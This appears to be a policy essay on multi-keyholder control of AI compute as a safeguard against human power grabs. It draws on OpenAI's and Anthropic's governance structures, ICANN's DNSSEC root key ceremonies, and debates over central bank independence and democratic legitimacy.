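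In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public mission against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

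This gives an outside official a reason to defend the structure, something the 2023 board lacked. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in such a position. For this reason, the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, can observe the company's board but not vote on it.

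Altman or someone he designates still makes the ordinary decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, and the model comes out if the safety committee does nothing. If the committee held a required key, the model couldn't run without the committee's action.

The agreement may not be permanent. If the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

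### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to solve the problem by letting people with no financial stake choose directors. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a special class of shares that let the trustees elect a gradually growing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Directors chosen by the trust first became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, according to a company announcement that the business ethicist Kingston quotes.

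The trust's majority on Anthropic's board lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors it had chosen, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the seat was still empty on October 7. The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could generally break a tie, so the other three could have won any ordinary vote by voting together. The trust lost its majority through a vacancy it was responsible for filling, not through an attack.

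The trust is meant to have five trustees, who elect their own successors for one-year terms. It recently added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve (Anthropic (2026)), and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees own no shares in the company. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and the law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

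Anthropic began selling shares to the public on November 19. Its *S-1*, filed beforehand for investors, describes how control is split between the trust and a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The co-founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute that percentage.

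*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could respond to a dangerous decision by replacing directors, who could then replace the chief executive. This might take weeks, and the trustees would first have to find out about the decision. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. It is much less clear who would make the final decision on releasing a model that some directors thought too dangerous.

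Whether the trust could survive a serious fight with the founders depends on who can change it. An earlier version of the rules let a large majority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's designers called this a "failsafe", while the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that it might leave the trust with little real power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The same combination defeated OpenAI's board, although Anthropic's employees would need to vote instead of threatening to quit.

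So the trust has the formal power to choose most of the board, but the founders have most of the practical leverage. They run the company, know its technology and probably have the loyalty of its staff. No public clash has tested this. The balance should shift as founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough of them have gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says the board will at that point divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This would slow down an investor trying to take over the board through elections, but not someone who had captured the trust, if the trust kept its power to remove directors between elections.

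Letting trustees choose their successors removes the need for an outside appointer, but it makes any capture permanent. If seven keyholders filled their own vacancies by majority vote, a plotter who won over four of them could decide every later appointment. Even without a plot, people tend to choose successors who think as they do, so the keyholders would come to share more of the weaknesses that make joint capture likely. Keyholders could suggest candidates, but someone outside the group should have to approve them.

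### Long terms or short ones

Long terms slow an appointer who wants to fill the seats with allies, but they also give a plotter more time to buy the current keyholders. The table compares the two risks for seven keyholders with evenly staggered terms and a threshold of four. It assumes that each keyholder has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of being bought each year, and then stays bought until the term ends.

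| Length of term | A seat opens every | One appointer has four keys after | Average number bought at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 6 months | 2 years | 0.2 |
| 7 years | 1 year | 4 years | 0.5 |
| 14 years | 2 years | 8 years | 0.9 |
| 28 years | 4 years | 16 years | 1.7 |

Long terms look better if one person makes all the appointments. Seven-year terms let a president fill four seats in a single term of office, and even with 14-year terms, fewer than one keyholder in seven is bought at any time. Filling four seats should take longer than any appointer can expect to stay in power, which is impossible to guarantee for a prime minister with no term limit.

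If three independent appointers take turns, none of them will ever have four appointees holding keys at once, however often seats open. Shorter terms then do little harm, and they limit the damage from each bribe. Sharing the appointments therefore seems more useful than lengthening the terms. Very short terms would still be a mistake for keyholders who need technical knowledge, because those keyholders would leave just as they had learned to recognize a misleading request.

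Keyholders should serve only one term, because a person who hopes for a second has a reason to please whoever grants it. In 2016, for example, the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge on the WTO's Appellate Body, and openly cited rulings he had taken part in. His colleagues almost certainly understood that their own rulings could be held against them in the same way. Anthropic's trustees need their fellow trustees' votes every year to stay in office, so a lone dissenter could lose the seat quickly.

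A ban on reappointment makes the keyholder's next job more important. A 50-year-old who leaves after seven years may want to work for the developer or the government, and either could offer a job without putting anything in writing. Barring former keyholders from those jobs for several years would help, provided their pension is generous enough to make the ban bearable. Choosing people near the end of their careers is cheaper, though more of them will fall ill or die in office.

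### Removing a keyholder who has been bought

Strong protection against dismissal is dangerous when a keyholder really is corrupt. Cook can stay at the Federal Reserve during her lawsuit without much risk, because she has one vote among several and her colleagues see how she uses it. A bribed keyholder who kept a working key for a year could help approve the one compute job a plotter needed.

A key can be suspended quickly without replacing its holder. Suppose five of the other six keyholders can suspend it for 30 days, and a job still needs four signatures. A plotter who controls three keyholders can't suspend anyone, and suspending an opponent wouldn't supply the missing fourth signature. Suspension makes it easier to stop work, because with only six active keys, three refusals block a job instead of four. Allowing only one suspension at a time would prevent keyholders from using suspensions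 to shut down the cluster.

Permanently removing a keyholder should require proof of a listed offense, such as taking money or sharing the key, before a tribunal that no appointer controls. The keyholder would get notice, the evidence and a chance to reply. The accuser should not sit on the tribunal or choose the replacement, and Cook's complaint about the White House committee shows why. If the tribunal upholds the charge, the deputy serves the rest of the term.

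The tribunal would have to decide within the 30 days or explain why it needed a short extension. Bribery can be hard to prove that fast, so some guilty keyholders would get their keys back. This danger is limited as long as the other keyholders know whom to watch and a plotter still needs three more signatures.

### When the protected people are the wrong ones

Rules that protect honest keyholders from removal also protect a plotter's allies. Poland's voters replaced the Law and Justice government in October 2023, but the judges it had put on the Constitutional Tribunal stayed because they had nine-year terms. The new government could either accept their rulings or break the rules that made the tribunal independent. From March 2024 it refused to publish the tribunal's rulings, a tactic Law and Justice had used against the old tribunal in 2016.

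Keeping the disputed judges out would have been much easier than removing them. Every new keyholder should therefore wait several months for a working key, as new officials at an international body would, while the outgoing keyholder or a deputy continues to serve. During that time, a court outside the appointer's control could check whether the seat was vacant and the appointer had followed the rules. In Poland, this delay would have kept Duda's overnight ceremony from taking immediate effect, and the tribunal's ruling a few hours later would have come in time.

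## What does the internet's root key ceremony show about choosing keyholders?

Since 2010, unpaid volunteers have helped guard a cryptographic key at the top of the internet's address system. ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet names, chooses the volunteers under published rules, usually replaces them one or two at a time, and films them at work. Few existing arrangements are as similar to a group of compute keyholders, although the volunteers have a much easier job.

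### What the root key protects

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use to reach each other. The original system couldn't detect forged answers, so an attacker could send a bank's customers to a fake site. DNSSEC, a later addition, lets software check answers against cryptographic signatures. The signatures show that nobody has altered an answer on the way, but they don't identify who controls a name.

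The signatures form a chain. The root zone, which lists all the top-level domains such as .org, contains a signed record of .org's key. The .org zone contains a similar record for example.org. Software follows this chain up to the root key, which it already trusts. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) calls this key the system's single trust anchor. With one key at the top, software doesn't need to store a separate key for each of more than a thousand top-level domains.

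The U.S. government once considered dividing the root key among organizations. In a 2008 government diagram, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, several operators each hold a share of the key and must combine some or all of the shares to use it. The system that started in 2010 instead leaves the key with ICANN and requires outsiders to help activate it.

The root key signs only other keys. Verisign, which maintains the root zone, signs the zone's contents with a working key (CircleID, *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, 2023). Verisign changes this working key every three months, so ICANN normally holds four ceremonies a year to sign the new ones.

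### Inside a ceremony

ICANN keeps the root key at two matching sites, one near Los Angeles and one in Culpeper, Virginia. Each site stores the key in devices that erase it if someone opens, drops or shakes them, according to ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023). The devices are in a safe inside a cage in a locked room, and armed guards watch the building.

ICANN's IANA staff, who manage the root zone, run the ceremonies. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out who must take part.

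| Task | People required | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | A ceremony administrator and an internal witness | Staff |
| Open the safes | One of two controllers for each safe | Staff |
| Switch on the device that holds the key | Three of seven crypto officers | Volunteers |
| Rebuild the key that decrypts the backups | Five of seven recovery key share holders | Volunteers |

Using the root key takes at least seven people in four roles. ICANN says that in practice it takes at least a dozen, partly because people elsewhere have to grant access to the building.

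Each officer keeps the metal key to a deposit box inside one of the safes. The box contains a smartcard, and three officers' cards together switch on the device. The cards' security depends on the boxes, so all the cards can share one PIN, which is printed in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025).

Staff start a laptop from a read-only disc and load Verisign's request from a memory stick. The laptop calculates a fingerprint of the request and displays it as a list of words, which in one ceremony began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign employee reads aloud the word list for the file Verisign sent, and everyone compares it with the screen. The administrator then tells the program to sign.

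This check would have helped at Bybit, where every signer relied on the same false display. It still depends on the laptop's software being trustworthy, so IANA publishes a copy of the software for outsiders to examine. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* also provides the script from the August 2026 ceremony with notes on what happened, the signing logs and footage from three audit cameras. Anyone can watch the ceremonies live online.

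Outside auditors have found no exceptions in sixteen consecutive audits of the root key system, according to IANA (2026). But small departures from the script are common. A crypto officer who attended the April 2025 ceremony wrote for LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that it was the first in two years without a departure.

### Three to use the key, five to recover it

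The seven recovery holders don't normally attend the ceremonies. They keep their smartcards in sealed bags in different parts of the world and prove once a year that they still have them. If the devices at both sites failed, any five holders could travel to a site and help restore the key from an encrypted backup.

The two thresholds suit different tasks. If each volunteer has a 70% chance of being able to travel on a given date, at least three of seven could come 97% of the time, but at least five could come only 65% of the time. A 65% chance is too low for a ceremony held every three months. It matters less for a recovery that may never happen, and requiring five people makes it harder for anyone to assemble a second copy of the key. A compute scheme could similarly require three signatures for an ordinary job and five for a change to the rules.

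Officers could block a ceremony at one site only if at least five of the seven there refused to take part. But ICANN could move the ceremony to the other site, which has seven officers of its own. So under the normal rules, preventing any use of the root key would take refusals from ten of the fourteen officers, five at each site.

IANA says its combinations of people keep the chance of finding a group willing to collude below one in a million, if 5% of participants are dishonest. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. The chance of finding a dishonest controller for both safes is 0.95%, and the chance that one particular administrator and one particular witness are both dishonest is 0.25%. If these risks are independent, the chance that all of this happens together is

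0.0038 × 0.0095 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.00000009,

or about one in 11 million. But the administrator, the witness and the controllers all work for the same organization. If there were a 5% chance that an order from management won over all the staff at once, the chance of a successful plot would be 5% × 0.38%, or about one in 5,300. Without the volunteers it would be one in 20. Most of the protection against ICANN itself therefore comes from the outsiders.

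### Do seven people control the internet?

According to ICANN's *The Problem with "The Seven Keys"* (2017), the root key serves only to authenticate DNS data, and no key makes the internet work or stop working. ICANN was rebutting the claim, often made by journalists, that a handful of people hold the keys to the internet, as in Business Insider's *The Internet Is Actually Controlled By 14 People*.

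About fifty people take part directly in the ceremonies. Of these, 21 are volunteers: seven officers for each of the two sites and seven recovery holders. Three officers who conspired would still need staff to let them into the room and open the safes. Someone who stole the root key would still have to get forged answers to people's computers, and would also face the separate certificates that websites use for encryption.

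Being unable to use the key could do more damage than the myth suggests. Verisign normally has at least 33 days of signatures left when a ceremony is due. If they ran out, software that checks signatures would start rejecting genuine answers, and many people would lose access to websites and email.

### Who may volunteer

ICANN calls the volunteers Trusted Community Representatives. In its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA asks for people of integrity and sound judgment who understand the DNS and speak English. Deep technical knowledge is not the main requirement. IANA also wants the group to be diverse in geography, culture, skills and experience. Candidates must pass a background check, which covers their finances where national law allows it.

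The volunteers are unpaid, though they can ask for travel costs and a stipend. ICANN therefore can't punish them by cutting a salary, but most presumably have an employer who could pressure them. The role can be unpaid only because an officer attends one or two ceremonies a year. Compute keyholders who had to question applicants every week would need salaries.

Representatives may not come from ICANN, Verisign or Public Technical Identifiers, the ICANN affiliate that formally runs the root key. The original rules, set out in ICANN's *TCR Selection 2010* (2010), also excluded anyone affiliated with the U.S. Department of Commerce. ICANN was then managing the root key on the department's behalf, according to DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010). The U.S. government gave up its oversight of the root in 2016, and the criteria no longer mention the department.

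This change makes sense, since the department no longer has a formal role. But read literally, the criteria now allow an official of any government to hold a smartcard, including the government whose police can enter both sites. A compute scheme should decide whom to exclude by asking who could benefit from controlling a keyholder, because a list of the organizations that currently run the system can miss a government, a large customer or an investor.

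Through IANA, ICANN picks the outsiders who are supposed to watch it. IANA chooses these volunteers from people who send in a statement of interest. It publishes the names and countries of those it selects but keeps its discussions about candidates private. ICANN has good reason to pick honest people, because the ceremonies exist to persuade the rest of the world to trust the key. An AI developer or government that chose its own overseers might care more about appearing to have oversight than about having it.

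### Replacing the volunteers

Officers have no fixed term, but IANA can retire them after five years. It retires at most one officer for long service at each ceremony, and postpones that retirement if another officer is already leaving. Departing officers stay until a successor can take over at a ceremony, and IANA keeps about ten people in reserve. Recovery holders have no term limit.

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a list of every ceremony, shows that IANA replaced no officers for six years after February 2016. IANA then replaced ten between August 2022 and November 2025, including two in California in February 2025 and one in Virginia that November. It also replaced two recovery holders in April 2024 and reissued the holders' cards.

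At the Virginia site, IANA replaced two officers in November 2022 and a third in April 2023. Within six months it had installed three new officers, enough to switch on the device, and within about three years it had replaced six of the seven. There is no sign of anything improper, and volunteers who have served for a decade may want to stop. But turnover this fast is a good reason for someone other than the operator to choose compute keyholders.

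In November 2025 ICANN appointed eight more representatives from four continents, according to NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025). The ceremony list shows no replacements in 2026, so most of the eight are presumably in reserve.

### A stuck safe and a pandemic

Two emergencies tested the ceremonies in 2020. On February 11, the day before a ceremony in California, staff found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. ICANN postponed the ceremony, a locksmith drilled the safe open, and the signing took place that Sunday, four days late.

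There was plenty of time because Verisign still had valid signatures. But the incident showed that whoever controls the building can have a locksmith open a safe without its controller. It is harder to extract the root key from the device that holds it, because the device would erase the key if someone drilled into it.

The pandemic was more serious because the officers could no longer travel. Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says*, reported that parts of the internet could stop working in July if ICANN couldn't get enough people into a room. For the ceremony on April 23, officers sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN, and staff used them while the officers watched online. The ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of three. The next one, in February 2021, did the same, and ICANN didn't hold another until October 2021.

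On April 7, about two weeks before the April ceremony, IANA had changed its policy to allow this. The current policy lets ICANN keep the extra signatures and hand them to Verisign as their dates approach. Executives of both organizations must approve advance signing, but the volunteers' approval isn't required.

These were sensible decisions, and everyone could see what ICANN was doing. But for a while, ICANN's staff were using the keys of the officers who were supposed to check them, and those officers' next chance to refuse was months away. Someone plotting a coup with AI would welcome an emergency that produced the same result. A compute scheme should therefore settle its emergency rules in advance. Those rules could let work that keyholders have already approved continue for a few weeks, while anything new waits for the keyholders or their deputies.

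### Changing the root key

On October 11, 2026, a new root key replaced one that had been signing since 2018. It was only the second such change. According to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, IANA generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, 21 months before it came into use.

Much of the software that checks signatures began to trust the new key automatically, 30 days after detecting it in the root zone with the old key's signature. Other systems needed a manual update. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's October 15 statement that the change had gone as planned, though ICANN was looking into reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated problems, including mail delays on some older servers. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

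The volunteers did not decide whether to make either change. ICANN postponed the first one from 2017 to 2018, and its board then approved it with one vote against and one abstention, according to *KSK vote was NOT unanimous* (Murphy, 2018). At the ceremony in August 2026, the officers helped produce four sets of signatures for others to choose from: one for going ahead with the second change, one for postponing it and two for backing out. Compute keyholders who sign several alternatives in advance should say who may choose among them, and under what conditions.

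AI chips would also need a way to accept new keys, because keyholders will lose keys and signature methods will become outdated. A public waiting period like the one for the root key would give people time to object to an unauthorized replacement. As a further safeguard, the people who run the checking software decide which root key it trusts, so they could together switch to another if ICANN misused its key. AI chips could not have this safeguard, because if their owners could choose which keys the chips trust, a developer planning a power grab could replace all the keyholders at once.

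### Checking a script and judging a request

The volunteers check whether everyone is following a published procedure. They know the date months ahead, the request is nearly the same each time, and thousands of strangers could spot a mistake in the recordings. Olaf Kolkman, one of the officers in Virginia, described the ceremonies as "remarkably uneventful" (Kolkman (2017), in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*).

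Compute keyholders would have to judge whether a job should run. The applicant might be lying, the details might be secret, and honest keyholders could disagree. No root key officer appears to have ever refused to take part because of what a request contained, so sixteen years of ceremonies provide almost no evidence of how volunteers would behave if a president or chief executive demanded a signature.

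The volunteer officers help sign Verisign's working key for the next three months, but they don't see or approve the entries that Verisign will sign with it. If ICANN and Verisign used that key to redirect a country's top-level domain, the officers' first chance to withhold their help would be the next ceremony. Keyholders who approved a model configuration for three months, without seeing what its users asked it to do, would be in the same position.

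The volunteers also don't control the rules. A committee of representatives from ICANN and its affiliate can amend the practice statement, and can do so with immediate effect if it thinks security requires it. In a disaster, management can approve departures from the normal controls. If the root key were lost, IANA could create an interim one within 48 hours, although the operators of checking software would need at least 30 days' notice to install it. These powers make a deadlock much less likely, but if a compute operator had them, its keyholders could not restrain it.

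The volunteers live in many countries, but both sites are in the United States, so the US government could seize the equipment or refuse visas to the foreign volunteers. A third site abroad would make the key harder to shut down but no harder to misuse, because a plotter would need only one site. A foreign keyholder should therefore be able to use their compute key from abroad, rather than depend on a card in a safe in the host country.

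The physical routine is easier to copy. A compute scheme could adopt the separate reading of the request, the published software, the yearly proof that keyholders still have their keys, and the rule that nobody may hold two trusted roles. It could also allow cameras and outside auditors at the parts of the process that aren't secret, such as installing a new keyholder or changing the keys that the chips accept.

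## Should keyholders answer to voters or be insulated from them?

Keyholders can't stop an elected leader from misusing the compute if that leader can replace them. But if nobody can replace them, a few people whom no voter chose can shut off machines that hospitals, companies and the army depend on. Long single terms and protection from dismissal reduce the first danger but add to the second.

President Trump wrote in September 2026 that AI needed only a "strong and smart" president as a guardrail, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The better argument for his view is that power over something so important should belong to someone voters can remove.

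### The case against guardians

Plato argued that "guardians", an elite with superior knowledge and virtue, should rule. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) calls this idea the main rival to democracy. He explains that it appeals to people because they already trust doctors and pilots with their lives, so trusting experts with the government seems reasonable too. He answers that experts should advise rather than rule, just as patients take a doctor's advice but still decide whether to have the treatment.

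Dahl adds that governing means weighing one good against another, and that science cannot determine how much freedom to give up for security. Guardians who start out honest will probably abuse their power within a few years or generations. He also asks who would choose the first guardians, whether they would pick their own successors, and how anyone could remove bad ones. Designers of a key scheme have to answer the same questions.

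In the lecture *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) considers nuclear weapons, the case where rule by experts looks most attractive. He argues that the hardest decisions about them are moral, such as whether to destroy an enemy's cities after losing your own, and that strategists have no special skill at making them. Strategists also make practical mistakes. The United States put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the American center that would have warned of an attack had no reliable backup power supply.

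In the same lecture, Dahl distinguishes power that people delegate, and can take back, from power they give away, and can recover only by revolution. Handing over compute keys could easily amount to giving power away. A parliament can amend a law that judges enforce, but it can't change what locked chips require unless their designers gave it a way to do so.

The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* argues that starting a nuclear war is probably the most consequential decision a state can make, so a democracy must not take that decision away from its people. Running AI that could subdue a rival country might soon be just as consequential.

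Dahl was arguing against giving anyone "complete and final authority" over a government, whereas keyholders could only refuse computing jobs. They couldn't pass a law, raise a tax or imprison anyone, which makes them more like judges than like Plato's guardians. The comparison with judges gets weaker as more of the state and the economy runs on AI, because a power to refuse all computing would then be a power over nearly everything.

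### Why voters might bind a future leader

A government that pays ransom to free a hostage encourages more kidnapping. It would do better to promise never to pay, but each time someone is kidnapped it has a good reason to break the promise. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* uses this example to show why limiting policymakers' discretion can improve outcomes, and explains that a promise is credible only if breaking it would hurt whoever made it.

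In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility*, Majone (1996) applies this reasoning to democracies. Each new majority can undo what the last one promised, so a majority that wants a promise to last has to entrust it to an institution that doesn't change hands at the next election. Majone would leave redistribution to elected politicians, because the people who lose from it deserve a vote on it.

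The case for such a commitment is even stronger for power grabs than for inflation. Nearly every politician today would promise not to use AI to stay in office. But a president who controls the strongest AI, is about to lose an election and expects to be prosecuted has powerful reasons to break that promise. Voters can punish a government for inflation at the next election, but after a successful coup there may not be another election.

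*The Politician and the Judge*, an economic model of when officials should face re-election, gives a further reason to insulate keyholders from voters. Elections let the public remove bad officials, but they also tempt officials to do what is popular when they know it is wrong. In the model, officials who don't face voters are the better choice when the public knows little about the right decision and is slow to learn how it turned out. Both conditions are likely when requests for compute are secret.

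Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, accepts the argument from commitment but thinks it would justify letting unelected officials run nearly everything, because almost every part of government has trouble keeping promises. He also rejects expertise as a reason for insulation, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians (The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*). He therefore sets seven conditions for insulating an agency (reprinted in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*). Tucker wrote them for central banks and regulators, so the last column of the table extends them to a case he didn't consider.

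| Tucker's condition | Control of inflation | Keys against power grabs |
|---|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Yes, often as a number | Only for a short list of uses |
| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Yes | Probably, since few people want a coup |
| Politicians can't credibly commit to the policy | Yes | Yes, even more so |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can assess them | Mostly | Not yet, because no prototype exists |
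| The agency makes no big choices about values or distribution and doesn't materially shift political power | Disputed since 2008 | Doubtful if keyholders can refuse anything |
| Legislators can oversee the agency | Yes | Hard when requests are secret |
| Society can reward officials with esteem | Yes | Probably |

The fifth condition is the most serious problem. Defenders of keys can say that keyholders prevent other people from shifting political power. That is a good answer when keyholders refuse to run a model that obeys one official's illegal orders, but a poor one when they decide whether the army or the hospitals should get more chips.

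### What central banks can teach

In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Larry Summers compared 16 rich countries over the period 1955 to 1988. Those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, where central banks were most independent, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, where they were least independent.

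But independence may not have caused the difference. Adam Posen argued in the same year that where banks and investors have political influence, they secure both low inflation and an independent central bank to defend it. If he is right, copying the German law into a country where they lack that influence would achieve little. A 1992 study by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with low inflation in rich countries but not in poorer ones, where the turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation better. How long keyholders stay in their posts may likewise be a better guide to their independence than the legal protections they have.

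Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, gives another reason politicians give up this power. Left-wing parties gain from an independent central bank because voters don't trust them to control inflation. This may be why Britain's Labour government gave the Bank of England its independence in 1997. A leader or company suspected of planning a power grab might accept outside keyholders for the same reason.

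Summers himself has come to doubt central bank independence. He told Tucker in 2017 that it might no longer be justifiable in its current form, because inflation was too low and central banks were making choices closer to ordinary politics. Tucker replied that elected politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus needed after 2008, partly because low interest rates angered savers, who vote in large numbers. Katz and Miran (2024) want to keep the Federal Reserve free from daily political pressure, but blame its current governance for groupthink and for letting it expand into political areas such as banking regulation. Keyholders who began by blocking coups could similarly expand into industrial policy.

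A great advantage of inflation as a goal is that anyone can look up the figure every month. If British inflation misses its target by more than one percentage point, the Bank of England's governor must explain why in an open letter. Keyholders have no comparable measure of success. Judging them by the number of requests they refuse or approve would reward them for either blocking harmless work or signing everything.

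### Fair procedures and good results

Political scientists hold that a decision can be legitimate because the people it binds had a fair say in it, or because it works out well for them. Unelected central bankers can draw part of their legitimacy from good results, provided elected politicians set their goal.

Keyholders could rarely show voters that they had done their job well, because the public can't see the coups they prevented. Suppose a dangerous request has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The chance that none arrives in ten years is about 60%, so keyholders who signed everything without reading it would probably have a perfect record. Careful keyholders would look worse, because the public would see the harm caused by their mistaken refusals.

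Keyholders would therefore depend more than central bankers on how they got their power. A legislature should approve the scheme after public debate, and no single politician should choose most of the keyholders. Tucker's conditions for appointments include this second rule, which he calls "dual key". He also warns that voters can throw out a bad government without losing faith in the system, but can't vote out unelected officials, so anger at those officials can turn into anger at the system.

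In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg justifies democracy as the political order least likely to be captured by one group for its own ends. On this view, keyholders insulated from voters can be democratic as long as they make capture harder, but they lose that justification once a group captures them.

### Whom the public trusts with AI

Americans don't much trust the government or companies, the two obvious candidates to control AI. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

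In more recent polls, most American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interest (Johnson (2026), *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*), and over half oppose companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos (2026), *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). But a November Reuters-Ipsos poll reported by EconoTimes found that 56% of registered voters also disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, while 26% approved.

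The wording of such questions matters, but all five surveys that Roser (2026) compares in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In a recent Pew survey that offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

These results support giving neither companies nor presidents sole control, but they don't show that people would trust a judge, an ally or a UN agency instead. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a demand that insulated keyholders would do little to satisfy. Trust is also different from authority, since a president whom most people distrust on AI was still elected, while a popular keyholder would not have been.

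In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Other countries might therefore accept a European keyholder more readily than an American or Chinese one.

### An elected leader who breaks no law

Prospect's *Democratic tyranny* argues that a country can have elections without limits on power. Suppose a president wins a fair election and the legislature passes a law replacing tax inspectors, police commanders and election officials with AI systems that take instructions from the president's office. A court full of the president's appointees upholds the law. The president then asks for enough compute to run the systems.

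Keyholders who answer to voters through the president or the legislature would sign. Insulated keyholders could refuse, but they would be overruling everyone the country had elected. It can also be hard to judge when to refuse. In Hungary and Poland, adding judges or lowering their retirement age looked like an ordinary reform.

Dahl's argument against guardians gives keyholders a reason to refuse some requests. His main complaint is that the people couldn't remove guardians or take back power from them, and the same would be true of a leader whose obedient AI ran the police and counted the votes. Keyholders could therefore ask whether voters would still be able to reverse the decision at the next election. Under this test, they would approve AI work on a foolish tax policy or a harsh immigration law, but refuse work that put election officials under the president's command.

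This test works badly when a leader entrenches power gradually. Voters could reverse any one of ten small steps on its own, but perhaps not all ten together. Keyholders would need to track the combined effect, for example by counting how many police and election systems take orders from one office without anyone else's approval. Critics would also accuse them of partisanship, sometimes fairly, since keyholders who dislike a president will see entrenchment more readily than those who don't.

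### Foreign keyholders without a mandate

An official from an allied country can't claim to represent the host country's voters. Dahl argues that a democracy must include nearly all adults subject to its laws, which gives foreigners living abroad no vote. But he also quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint that Parliament never saw a question through the eyes of working men, who couldn't vote. People abroad whom a country might dominate with AI are in a similar position, because nobody in that country's government has to consider their interests.

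A foreign keyholder has a good claim to refuse a computing job aimed at other countries, but a much weaker claim to interfere in the host country's politics. Unfortunately, allied keyholders are most likely to be useful against a coup in the host country, where their claim is weaker. Voters there could solve this by consenting in advance, through a treaty that their legislature or a referendum approves. The foreign keyholder would then be enforcing the voters' earlier decision.

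Some countries already let foreigners make important decisions. The 1995 peace agreement that ended Bosnia's war gave three of the nine seats on the country's constitutional court to judges chosen by the president of the European Court of Human Rights. These judges can't be citizens of Bosnia or a neighboring country. The arrangement has lasted, but many Bosnian Serb politicians have never accepted it, and in 2023 the Bosnian Serb parliament passed a law to stop applying the court's decisions. An international envoy annulled the law.

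Several Caribbean countries also send their final appeals to judges in London, but they can leave, as Barbados did in 2005. A right to leave makes foreign keyholders easier to justify, because voters can take back the power they delegated. The notice period for leaving should include an election, so that one president can't withdraw just before a coup.

### Between a veto and a vote

Designers can give elected politicians more control without letting them replace keyholders at will. Each way of doing so makes some power grab easier.

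| Design | Power grab it reopens |
|---|---|
| Keyholders may refuse only listed uses | A plot that uses AI in a way the list doesn't cover |
| Keyholders publish objections but can't refuse | A coup by a leader who controls the media or can classify the objection |
| Keyholders can delay a job but not stop it | Slow entrenchment by a leader who can wait |
| A supermajority of legislators can override a refusal | Entrenchment by a party that has won a landslide |
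| A referendum can override a refusal | Entrenchment by a popular leader, or dominance over other countries |

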